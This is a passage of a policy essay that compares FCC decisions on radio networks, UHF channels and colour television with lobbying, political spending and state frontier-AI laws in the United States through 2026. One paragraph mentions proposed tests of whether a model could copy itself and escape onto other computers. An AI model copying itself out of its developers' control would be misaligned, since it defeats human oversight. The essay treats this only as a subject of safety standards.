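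In October 1941 the FCC softened several rules. It allowed two-year contracts and limited options on time, both of which Mutual had wanted. It also indefinitely suspended the ban on owning two networks, so that RCA would not have to sell one in a hurry. NBC and CBS sued anyway. In *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court held that the FCC's powers went beyond engineering and covered the contracts between stations and networks. Justice Murphy dissented because he thought Congress had never given the FCC this power, though he did not question the aims of the rules.

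The Court did not rule on the ban on owning two networks, because the FCC was not enforcing it. RCA had already turned the Blue network into a separate company, which it sold in October 1943 to Edward Noble, owner of the Life Savers sweets business, for $8 million. The Blue became the American Broadcasting Company (ABC). The sale created an independent competitor, but NBC stayed well ahead because RCA kept the more profitable Red network.

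The networks had every advantage in the technical record that Wagner's theory of information capture predicts. Casebriefs' summary of *National Broadcasting Co., Inc. v. United States* counts 73 days of hearings and almost 100 witnesses, 45 of whom the networks called. The networks lost partly because Mutual was a national competitor with specific complaints, such as one about the World Series. Members of Congress had also long demanded action against a network monopoly, and Fly, who still chaired the FCC, agreed with them. The FCC could enforce its decision by refusing to renew licences. No listener had to replace a radio, so the networks could not argue that the rules would make millions of radios useless.

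### Mixing old and new television channels

The FCC later applied these rules to television unchanged. They could free a station from an exclusive contract, but they did not help a network in a city with too few stations.

From 1948 television had 12 channels, numbered 2 to 13, in the very-high-frequency (VHF) band. The FCC's 1945 table had assigned them to the 140 largest markets. By 1948 the FCC was receiving many applications for stations, and new evidence showed that the table had placed some stations too close together. On 30 September 1948 the FCC stopped processing applications for new stations, a "freeze" that lasted until April 1952. During the freeze, the 108 stations already authorised could build up audiences with no new competitors, and the public bought millions of sets that received only VHF channels.

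The FCC needed more spectrum and turned to the ultra-high-frequency (UHF) band, between 470 and 890 MHz, which became channels 14 to 83. Several broadcasters proposed moving all commercial television there, which would have put every station on an equal footing but left existing sets unable to receive any commercial station. The FCC instead kept VHF and added UHF. It still had to decide whether to give each city only one kind of channel or a mix of both.

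In its *Sixth Report and Order* (1952), the FCC chose to mix VHF and UHF stations in the same cities. VHF signals travelled further, so the FCC wanted to spread them over as many communities as possible, including some in every state, to reach people in the countryside. But stations on the same channel had to be far apart, which left many cities with only one or two VHF channels. Without UHF, those cities could have had no other stations. The FCC expected manufacturers to build sets for both bands once UHF stations were on the air. It admitted that the UHF stations might struggle at first but would not let "immediate considerations" obscure the long-range goal of a competitive national service.

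According to *The Darkened Channels*, a 1962 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, CBS, RCA and DuMont all objected to mixing VHF and UHF stations in the same city. CBS warned that UHF stations would be at a serious competitive disadvantage, and suggested using only UHF in cities where the FCC could not provide three VHF channels. The FCC thought UHF would do better than FM had, because FM had faced a fully developed competitor in AM. *The Darkened Channels* counters that FM had struggled even though it was technically better than AM, while UHF was technically worse than VHF.

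Detroit illustrates the difficulty for a fourth network. It was the country's fifth largest metropolitan area, and the FCC gave it three VHF and three UHF channels. The VHF stations were a CBS affiliate on channel 2, an NBC affiliate on channel 4 and an ABC-owned station on channel 7. A fourth network could ask one of these stations to carry some of its programmes, but the station would usually give the best evening hours to its main network. Otherwise it could use a UHF station, which families with older sets could watch only after buying a converter and often a new aerial. Advertisers paid for viewers, so a UHF station would start with little money for programmes that might persuade families to buy converters. The city's school board also asked for a VHF channel, but the FCC refused. Granting the request would have meant taking channel 11 from Toledo and moving channel 12 from Flint to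 Bay City-Saginaw, according to the decision printed in Broadcasting Telecasting (1952).

Detroit was better off than most markets, since only 33 of the 100 largest had more than two VHF channels. In a market with two, one was usually an NBC affiliate and the other a CBS affiliate, so even ABC had to look for spare hours on those stations or use UHF.

By May 1954, 127 UHF stations and almost twice as many VHF stations were on the air. Five UHF stations had already closed, and the FCC had cancelled 54 permits to build others. Some UHF stations did well against one VHF competitor, but those facing two or more were losing a lot of money. Since popular programmes were on VHF, the public had little reason to pay extra for a set that also received UHF. Manufacturers did not have to include UHF on new sets until 1964.

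The plan was also hard to change. Around the beginning of 1955, broadcasters asked the FCC to remove the commercial VHF channels assigned to Madison, Peoria, Hartford and Evansville, where only UHF stations were operating. The FCC refused at first because the applicants for the VHF channels had already spent time and money on their applications. It later agreed to reconsider, but let a VHF station open in Evansville in 1956 before deciding in 1957 that the city should have only UHF. The VHF licensee was then entitled to a hearing, which did not end until July 1961.

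The plan gave existing VHF stations a large advantage, but there is only weak evidence that they got it through influence. The two leading networks had opposed the plan's main feature. Robert Jones, a commissioner who dissented from the plan, wrote in 1961 that existing licensees had influenced the weight the FCC gave to economic and technical factors. He pointed out that the required distances between stations fitted nearly every station authorised before the freeze, and called the result "a tremendous windfall", but he described his account as reasonable speculation. The FCC also moved dozens of existing stations to new channels, according to TV Technology's *Fifty Years Of UHF TV*, but stations that moved within VHF did not lose viewers as they would have by moving to UHF.

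### DuMont

Allen B. DuMont Laboratories, which made television sets and equipment and ran the weakest of the four television networks, had the most to lose. In 1949 and 1950 it drew up a national plan that would have given nearly every city either VHF or UHF channels, but not both. Television Digest (1951) called the plan "painstaking". The FCC rejected it on technical grounds that critics have since questioned.

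DuMont then accepted some mixing and asked for at least four VHF channels in as many major markets as possible. Its plan would have given most communities the same channels as the FCC's. In its account of the dispute, printed in Broadcasting Telecasting, the FCC said it did not want to make four channels in the big cities its overriding aim because the law required a fair distribution among states and communities, and DuMont expected people in smaller towns to watch stations in larger ones. DuMont also opposed reserving channels for education, and in ten college towns it would have replaced a reserved VHF channel with a UHF one. CBS agreed that the main markets needed more VHF channels and asked for one more in Boston, Chicago and San Francisco.

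DuMont was arguing for its own survival, but it was right about UHF. In 1954 it bought a struggling UHF station in Kansas City, which already had three VHF stations, and closed it three months later at a considerable loss. Late that year it sold its most valuable station, in Pittsburgh, to raise cash. Most of its entertainment programmes ended in the spring of 1955, and the network closed in August 1956. Hyman Goldin, an FCC official, said in 1960 that DuMont would certainly have survived with four VHF stations in each of the top markets.

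There are other explanations for DuMont's failure. The TV Ratings Guide's *DuMont Television Network* (2023) points to its lack of a radio network. NBC, CBS and ABC already had affiliates, performers and advertisers from radio, and many of their radio affiliates applied for television stations. FlapperPress, a culture website, says AT&T also gave DuMont a poor share of the cables that carried programmes between cities. *Dumont Network*, an encyclopedia entry, reports the author Dennis Mazzocco's claim that NBC tried to make a deal with CBS and ABC to destroy DuMont, in which NBC and CBS would offer ABC their old programmes. The entry cites no document to support this.

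DuMont's ties to its largest outside investor, the film studio Paramount, also limited how many stations it could own. Allen DuMont had sold Paramount half of his interest in the company. The FCC allowed each owner up to five VHF stations and, according to EBSCO's *DuMont network*, applied that limit to the two companies together. DuMont had stations in New York, Washington and Pittsburgh, and Paramount had two elsewhere, so DuMont could not acquire a fourth. The rule was meant to stop any one company from becoming too powerful, but it held back the weakest network while NBC and CBS could each own five stations.

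DuMont had also benefited from the freeze. Its Pittsburgh station, the city's only commercial VHF station until 1957, carried some of the other networks' programmes, and DuMont used this to persuade stations in other cities to carry DuMont programmes.

ABC was also short of VHF outlets, but it survived. In 1953 it merged with United Paramount Theatres, a cinema chain that had separated from the Paramount studio, and the merger gave it far more money to spend on programmes. The shortage of channels probably left room for only one of ABC and DuMont, since a market with three VHF stations had one left after NBC and CBS had taken theirs. It doesn't explain why DuMont failed rather than ABC.

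### The colour standard

CBS had developed a colour system that sent complete red, blue and green pictures in rapid succession. A disc of coloured filters spun in front of the screen in time with the pictures, and the viewer's eye blended them into one. To avoid flicker, CBS had to send pictures faster and use fewer lines, 405 instead of the 525 on existing sets. A black-and-white set drew 15,750 lines a second (525 lines, 30 times a second), while a CBS colour broadcast needed 29,160 (405 lines, 72 times a second). Existing sets therefore needed an adapter to show the broadcast, even in black and white.

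RCA's colour system was compatible with existing sets, which would show its broadcasts in black and white. But in the tests of 1949 and 1950 its colours were poor and its equipment was hard to adjust. Coy (1950), the FCC's chairman, said in his speech *Color Television Standardization* that RCA had never reproduced flesh tones correctly. CBS had produced good colour with simple equipment. Coy did not think it fair to deprive 40 million families of colour because the owners of 7 or 8 million sets might have to pay for adapters.

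Coy also explained that the FCC was in a hurry because the number of black-and-white sets was growing so fast. If the FCC waited, it might have to consider only compatible systems, even if an incompatible one was better. He wanted to decide before the installed base, economists' term for equipment that customers already own, became too large to disturb.

Five of the seven commissioners were willing to wait for more tests if manufacturers would build new sets that could also show CBS broadcasts in black and white. The FCC had discouraged manufacturers in 1945 from making sets for both FM bands, but now it wanted sets for both television standards. It could not require them, and too few manufacturers would promise to make them, so it adopted the CBS system in October 1950.

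CBS offered licences to every manufacturer. TIME's *Radio* reported that CBS's president, Frank Stanton, suggested buyers might want to wait six months for a set with built-in colour, which could hurt sales of black-and-white sets. *The Following Program* (Dishman, 2013) gives estimates of $15 to $50 for an adapter and $60 to $150 for a converter that showed colour. Adapters for 8 million sets would have cost $120 million to $400 million, which supports RCA chairman David Sarnoff's claim that owners would have to spend hundreds of millions. A court put the cost at more than a billion dollars, which would be plausible only if most owners had bought the more expensive converters.

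RCA sued, and the set maker Pilot and a union of electrical workers joined the case. Charles Jolliffe, the former FCC engineer by then at RCA, swore that the FCC had never before set standards against the protests of almost all the industry's scientists and engineers. But the FCC had overruled most of the industry's experts in 1945, in a decision about FM. In *Radio Corp. of America v. United States* (1951), the Supreme Court upheld the order on 28 May and said that judges should not overturn such a decision merely because they thought it unwise. The suit had delayed the order by seven months. RCA announced in NBC Chimes (1951), a staff magazine, that it would go on demonstrating its improved system.

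CBS began regular colour broadcasts on five stations on 25 June 1951. By then, according to the Early Television Foundation, more than 10.5 million sets could not show them. The Foundation blames RCA's delaying tactics for the system's failure. The problem was already serious in 1950, though the delay let manufacturers sell some 2.5 million more incompatible sets. Whenever a station broadcast in CBS colour, it lost almost all its viewers and therefore its advertisers, but nobody would buy a colour set until there were enough colour programmes to watch. Television Digest (1950) had pointed out that the FCC did not explain in its first colour report whether it would force stations to broadcast in colour despite these losses.

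In October 1951 the Office of Defense Mobilization banned the manufacture of colour sets because of the Korean War. TIME's *Industry* reported that manufacturers refused to make CBS sets, and that CBS was glad to drop the project when the government restricted colour production. Meanwhile, an industry committee under Walter Baker, a vice-president of General Electric, worked on a compatible standard. Much of its core technology came from RCA. RCA (1953) petitioned the FCC to adopt the standard, citing more than 24 million black-and-white sets in use. The FCC agreed that December, and by then CBS also supported it.

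| Date | Sets that a new standard made obsolete, or would have | Number in use |
|---|---|---|
| June 1945 | FM sets for the old band | 400,000–500,000 |
| September 1950 | Black-and-white television sets | 7–8 million |
| June 1951 | Black-and-white television sets | more than 10.5 million |
| 1953 | Black-and-white television sets | more than 24 million |

By Coy's figures, about one family in six owned a set in 1950. By 1953 about half did, so his argument about fairness no longer favoured the families without one. The situation in 1950 also differed from 1945 in more than the number of sets. In 1945 most FM sets could still receive AM, and some large manufacturers had welcomed the new band. In 1950 almost every large manufacturer was making black-and-white sets and wanted to go on selling them. CBS was a broadcaster and did not at first plan to make sets, so it could win a ruling on how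 stations should broadcast but could not supply the sets needed to receive those broadcasts.

The FCC adopted a colour standard that an industry committee had written, and it was the kind RCA wanted. This is hard to call capture by Carpenter and Moss's test, however, because the new standard gave good colour and saved 24 million owners from buying adapters. RCA's system had also improved a great deal since 1950, so the FCC had a reason to change its mind apart from industry pressure.

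Colour television spread slowly despite its compatibility with black-and-white sets. According to Farrell and Shapiro's *Standard Setting in High-Definition Television* (1992), 106 of 158 stations in the 40 largest cities could transmit network colour programmes by 1957, but few families bought colour sets before the mid-1960s. Colour sets cost three to five times as much as black-and-white ones during the 1960s, and owners of old sets could watch the same programmes without buying anything. In 1965 NBC, whose parent company RCA sold colour sets, broadcast 4,000 hours in colour, compared with 800 on CBS and 600 on ABC. RCA at first licensed much of its colour technology to other manufacturers to get the system established, but after a few years it announced that it would stop.

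## Which AI companies are the incumbents

By the early 1950s RCA owned the strongest broadcasting network, sold black-and-white television sets and had developed much of the colour system that would replace those sets. It therefore led in the technology that threatened its existing business. Several AI companies now have similarly mixed interests. Which AI companies were incumbents in late 2026 depends on the kind of position one measures.

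### Where the companies stand

The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have the most capable models, with a clear lead according to the Center for American Progress in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It also lists Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as developers of frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest current level of capability. That level keeps rising, so a company can drop off the list if its models don't improve.

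Revenue can grow just as quickly. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, took in $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second, according to Williams (2026), *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. Third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, but the company made an operating loss, according to the account of its amended stock-market filing in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. It had also committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing power, about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. A firm with bills of that size has a great deal to lose if a cheaper rival takes its customers, so by this measure Anthropic is an incumbent at five years old.

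The picture is different for computing power, because some of Anthropic's competitors are also its suppliers. Williams lists Amazon, Google, Broadcom and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI, among the companies Anthropic has promised to pay. Google and Amazon also own shares in Anthropic. If Anthropic wins a customer from Google's own models, Google loses a sale but gets some of the money back as a supplier and shareholder. A rule that hurt Anthropic would therefore have mixed effects on Google.

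The older companies have an advantage in distribution. Google can put a model into its search engine, Microsoft into its office software and Meta into its social networks, where people come across it without looking for it. OpenAI and Anthropic had to attract their own users, although business customers who have built products on one company's model may find it expensive to switch to another.

| Company | Models | Computing power | Older business that AI could damage |
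|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | among the three leaders | rents most of it | none |
| Anthropic | among the three leaders | buys it from several companies, including rivals | none |
| Google | among the three leaders | owns it and sells it to others | search advertising |
| Microsoft | behind the leaders | owns it and sells it to others | office software |
| Meta | behind the leaders | owns much of it | social networks |
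| Amazon | develops its own | owns it and sells it to others | online shopping |
| SpaceX (xAI) | develops its own | owns it and sells it to others | the social network X |
| Nvidia | develops its own | designs the chips most others use | none, but rivals now design chips too |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI | behind the leaders | American export controls restrict their chips | none |

Access to government is harder to measure. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) names four technology executives on a White House advisory council on AI: Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Larry Ellison of Oracle and the investor Marc Andreessen. Only Zuckerberg and Huang run companies in the table, and neither Meta nor Nvidia is among the three leaders in models.

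Anthropic spent more than OpenAI on federal lobbying between April and June, $1.97 million against $1.2 million, but did not get better treatment. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's newest models off the public market. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to limit the launch of its next model, and officials cleared it for wide release within another two weeks. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank critical of the administration, suspects that the controls reflected hostility towards Anthropic but allows that they may have been legitimate.

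### Older industries, and firms on both sides

AM station owners had the most to lose from FM, which they did not build. Their counterparts today are mostly outside the AI industry. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists education, health care, finance, law and the media among the entrenched groups whose interests AI could threaten, and uses this as part of its argument against a central AI regulator. These groups, as well as AI companies, would try to influence such a regulator.

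These industries are more likely to seek limits on how people use AI than on how companies train it. For example, a rule that only licensed lawyers may give legal advice protects clients from a chatbot's mistakes and lawyers from a cheaper competitor. Bar associations could sincerely defend the rule and also profit from it. A frontier developer would probably oppose it, even if the developer supported safety rules for its own models.

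Google and Microsoft belong to both groups. Google earns most of its money from advertising, much of it beside search results, and people who get a direct answer from a chatbot have less reason to click on those ads. Microsoft charges for office software largely by the number of users, so an AI agent that does the work of several employees could cost it sales. But Google also makes some of the best models, and Microsoft rents computing power to AI developers and owns part of OpenAI.

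AM owners could safely neglect their FM stations because few independent stations had the money to compete with them. Google is less able to hold AI back because OpenAI and Anthropic have no search business to protect and can raise billions of dollars. Google could still gain from a rule that slowed all three companies equally, since its advertising income would last longer.

### What they have asked for

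In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. That month Microsoft also proposed licences for such models and for the data centres that run them. Critics saw the proposals as an attempt to keep out competitors. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that legislators who lack expertise turn to the firms they mean to regulate and write well-meaning rules that also protect those firms from competition.

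By 2026 much of the industry's political money was going the other way.

| Who | What they have asked for | How it could help them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Microsoft, 2023 | licences for the most capable models | newcomers would need permission |
| Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, 2025–26 | one light federal rulebook that overrides state laws | fewer duties for their companies |
| Anthropic | safety standards, transparency duties, export controls | it already publishes safety plans, and the controls hold back Chinese rivals |
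| Meta | light regulation, especially in the states | cheaper development and easier building of data centres |
| Nvidia | fewer limits on selling chips abroad | more customers |
| Mistral, a French start-up | an exemption from parts of the EU's AI law | lower costs than larger rivals |

Nvidia does best when many companies are training models, because each one has to buy chips. If licences limited the field to three or four developers, Nvidia would have fewer customers, and those customers could bargain harder or design their own chips, as Google already does. For the same reason, Nvidia has an interest in opposing export controls that Anthropic supports.

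The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz holds shares in many start-ups, and a regulatory cost that OpenAI would barely notice could close some of them. But it has also invested in OpenAI, so it has an interest in light rules for everyone, including the leading companies. Accusations of regulatory capture can serve such a firm's interests. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, questions the sincerity of companies that make these accusations and gives Andreessen Horowitz as an example.

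Developers of open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, are concerned that a rule might require them to monitor customers for misuse or to withdraw a dangerous model. OpenAI can do both because its leading models run on computers it controls, but DeepSeek cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Such a rule would raise rivals' costs much as Salop and Scheffman described, through a product standard that costs the leading firms almost nothing. It would also address a real danger, since nobody can withdraw a harmful model once it has spread.

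Anthropic's policy positions could also reflect either self-interest or concern about AI's risks. In 2025 it endorsed a California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety plans, as Anthropic was already doing. Its lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Export controls hurt its Chinese competitors, and the disclosure law requires little new work from it. But a company that believed its own warnings about AI would support the same policies.

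### Lobbying

Meta spent nearly $6 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, Google's parent Alphabet $5.3 million, Microsoft about $3 million and Nvidia $1.25 million. Anthropic spent more than double the $910,000 that Axios (2025) reported for the same quarter a year earlier. Together with OpenAI, these companies paid for 324 lobbyists, roughly three for every five members of Congress. Four years earlier, Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI had no lobbyists.

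These totals cover every subject a company lobbies on, not only AI. Meta, for example, sought immunity from lawsuits over children's safety, according to Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* gives a narrower figure of almost $130 million paid to Washington lobbyists in 2025 for work related to AI. The established companies Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most, while the newer AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic had some of the largest increases. Gold's (2026) *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* reports that the AI labs were also lobbying on antitrust law by the third quarter of 2026.

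### The 2026 midterms

AI companies and their investors also funded two rival networks of super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The spending figures below come from *Leading the Future* and *Public First*, two pages of Molly White's tracker at Citation Needed. The latest donation listed for Public First is from June 2026, so its totals may leave out later spending.

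| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million together | Anthropic, $20 million to an affiliated non-profit; Anthropic employees, about $3.2 million |
| Aim | a national framework that overrides state laws | stronger safeguards, and no freeze on state laws without them |
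| Spending | $37.6 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races |
| Largest race | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $13.2 million for Alex Bores |

The Brockmans gave as individuals, so their money does not establish OpenAI's position. Anthropic gave millions to the non-profit on condition that none of it went on elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). The networks also disagree less than their advertising suggests. Leading the Future wants a "national regulatory framework", which NOTUS, a Washington news site, calls a euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws. Congress twice rejected limits on state laws in 2025. Anthropic objects to freezing state laws "without adequate federal safeguards" (quoted in WYSU, 2026), so it could still accept pre-emption (federal law displacing state law) as part of a stricter bill.

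Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June. He finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future had removed a prominent opponent but not gained an ally. Leading the Future and Public First both supported Byron Donalds, the Republican candidate for governor of Florida. Leading the Future helped to fund a committee that backed him, while Public First ran advertisements praising his apparent opposition to pre-emption, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

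The networks' record of wins means little. Rep. Ted Lieu's office republished an article reporting that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed won their primaries. But committees can improve their record by giving to candidates who would win anyway, and *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes crypto committees doing this. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the most they spent on such a race was $4.8 million in support of Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Stan also reports that AI committees of all kinds spent $79 million on 68 seats.

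Some donors had already pulled back. During the summer, Meta took back $25 million of the $65 million it had put into four committees of its own, and Brockman reportedly cancelled a further $25 million gift to Leading the Future, according to *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026). In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Still, the spending may have influenced legislators who never became targets. A member of Congress who saw $8 million spent against Bores might decide not to sponsor a similar bill, and that decision would not show up in election results.

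### Studies of industry influence

Wei and colleagues tried to study that kind of influence directly by interviewing AI policy experts in 17 sessions in January and February 2024. The experts came from government, universities and advocacy groups, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The researchers showed each expert a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

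Experts in 15 of the interviews named agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider. One form was the claim that regulation would make the United States lose a race with China. Another was a company's own safety policy, which could become the model for a law. Ordinary advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews, and industry's influence on academic research came up in ten. Flooding officials with information, the central method in Wagner's theory, came up in only one.

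Most of the experts did not think that industry had captured American AI policy. They worried more that industry would get weak rules, or none, than that it would get rules to keep out competitors. Only three discussed competition. One said that developers were not yet trying to build barriers through regulation because they had not yet sold their products successfully. That reason no longer applies to a company with $17 billion in quarterly revenue. Another said that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run cost a billion dollars. This is still a good objection about fixed costs. A $10 million testing programme would be about 0.015% of Anthropic's yearly revenue at its third-quarter rate, and any company able to train a rival model could afford it too. The objection is weaker for rules that reach smaller developers, or for a licence that officials can refuse.

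The experts gave examples of how companies can influence the law. Cédric O, a former French official who had criticised the technology industry, helped found Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI law that would exempt the company. One American expert suggested that large companies may want their existing practices written into law, so that they avoid new spending while their competitors have to catch up.

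Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, drew 27 patterns of corporate capture from research and media coverage. They then looked for these patterns in 100 articles about the final negotiations over the EU's AI law and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and found 249 cases. The most common were narratives, such as the claim that regulation stifles innovation, and disputed or unlawful readings of existing law.

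This is a useful catalogue of methods, but the count depends on what journalists chose to report around four events, and it includes conduct that Carpenter and Moss would not accept as proof of capture. A chief executive who says that a rule will stifle innovation may be right, or may fail to persuade anyone. Wei and colleagues used a stricter standard, which required an outcome against the public interest caused by industry influence. They also warned against declaring capture while the debate was continuing.

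Dickinson cites Thomas Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) for the view that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes fast, companies know more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. These conditions make capture easier but not certain. All of them were present in television in 1950, yet the FCC chose the CBS colour system over the objections of almost every large manufacturer.

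Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that AI companies can use technical claims about safety to steer officials away from regulation and towards voluntary standards that favour the companies. The more familiar charge is the opposite, that leading developers exaggerate dangers to get licensing rules that keep out competitors. Both could be true, of different companies or of one company at different times. A developer's own voluntary test may delay a binding rule, and may later become a binding rule that its competitors have to meet.

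Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested part of Wagner's theory on a larger scale. They collected public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten federal agencies, and kept 2,664 after removing short and duplicate ones. They used language models to extract and help classify the sources each comment cited. For comments of equal length, businesses cited less than half as many sources as universities and advocacy groups. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations, which usually represent companies, cited more than three times as many legal sources as the companies did.

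Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for the idea that companies win by overwhelming officials with information. But their method cannot rule it out. Wagner was concerned with the volume of submissions, while the study holds the length of comments constant and excludes attached reports. Businesses also wrote 709 of the comments, more than any other group. And companies may prefer to make their case in meetings, which would not appear in the comments.

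None of these studies can show that a company caused a rule. The interviews record what informed people believe, and the news articles record what companies visibly tried. The comments show what officials received, but Tran and colleagues could not compare them with results, because many of the proposals had not led to any regulation. Even an official reply to a comment is weak evidence, since Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, cited by Tran and colleagues, found that about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Armstrong had better evidence in 1940, when he showed the FCC the confidential engineering reports that RCA had withheld four years earlier. Researchers who study AI companies rarely see such documents, which is why Wei and colleagues relied on interviews.

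## Licences and size thresholds in American AI law

Lawmakers in the United States have mostly considered two designs for regulating the most capable AI models. A licence requires a company to get official permission before it trains or releases a model. A size threshold gives a company duties once its computing power, revenue or spending passes a set figure, but lets it proceed without asking permission. By early December 2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws aimed at the largest developers, none of which requires a licence. Congress had passed no such law, but one of the three main pending bills would require approval for each release.

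### The 2023 proposal

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman proposed a three-part plan to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. A new agency would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities, and could take the licence away. It would write safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers. Independent auditors would check that companies complied. Altman wanted the agency to exempt start-ups and open-source projects below that scale.

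OpenAI had the world's best-known model at the time, so critics suspected it wanted the government to stop others from catching up. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman, warned the senators about regulatory capture. He feared rules so burdensome that only large companies could meet them, with little gain in safety. Marcus still supported a new agency, but the third witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, opposed one and preferred rules for particular uses of AI.

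The exemption for small developers weakens the simplest form of the charge, because a licence would have burdened only the few companies able to match OpenAI, such as Google, Meta and Anthropic. All of them could afford lawyers and testers. A licence could still have hurt them if it was delayed or refused. Meta had the most to fear because it favoured open-weight models, which it could not have withdrawn if it lost its licence.

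Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee, proposed a licence in a legislative framework in September 2023, but Congress never passed it. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead. By then Chinese developers had come much closer to OpenAI's models, and an approval step that bound only American firms would have helped them. OpenAI might have supported licensing in 2023 and opposed pre-release approval in 2025 purely out of self-interest, or because it worried mainly about safety in 2023 and about China in 2025.

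### California's first bill

Size thresholds got further than licences. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report any training run that used more than 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Nvidia's H100, the chip many developers used in 2024, can carry out about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. If it averages 40% of that, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then state legislators had used the same number.

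The California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm.

OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that Congress should make such rules. Wiener replied that Congress had not done so. Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz also opposed it. Elon Musk, who owned the rival developer xAI, supported it, although it would have covered his company too. The bill offered the leading developers a good opportunity to keep out challengers, so most of them may not have wanted regulation for that purpose. Alternatively, they may have wanted a federal agency they could hope to influence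 rather than a state law that California's attorney general would enforce.

Anthropic's influence on SB 1047 is unusually well documented. In July 2024 it wrote that it would support the bill if Wiener dropped a planned state agency for frontier models and limited lawsuits over safety plans that had not yet led to any harm. The August amendments removed the agency and narrowed the lawsuits, and Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. These changes reduced the burden on every large developer, including Anthropic's rivals. Another August amendment protected smaller firms by covering companies that adapt someone else's model only if they spend at least $10 million doing so.

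Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected to the size threshold, arguing that a small, specialised model might be as dangerous as a large one and that the threshold might give the public a false sense of security. Most of the companies that opposed the bill had not relied on that argument.

### The laws that passed

Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and they recommended starting with transparency. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It kept the 10²⁶ figure but dropped the shutdown requirement, the audits and the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. Most of its duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

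New York softened its RAISE Act in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The technology industry lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul, and she signed the bill in December after legislators agreed to amend it to resemble California's law. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. These changes again suggest that companies weakened a rule, but there is no similar sign that they made one harder for newcomers to meet.

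| | SB 1047, California (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York (as amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | as SB 53 |
| Main duties | safety plan, shutdown capability, yearly audit, no release at unreasonable risk | published safety framework, report on each new model, incident reports within 15 days | published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
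| Largest penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Companies in favour | xAI's owner; Anthropic, cautiously | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, once Hochul had signed |
| Companies against | OpenAI, Meta, Google, Andreessen Horowitz | Andreessen Horowitz; OpenAI wanted federal or European compliance to count instead | Andreessen Horowitz |

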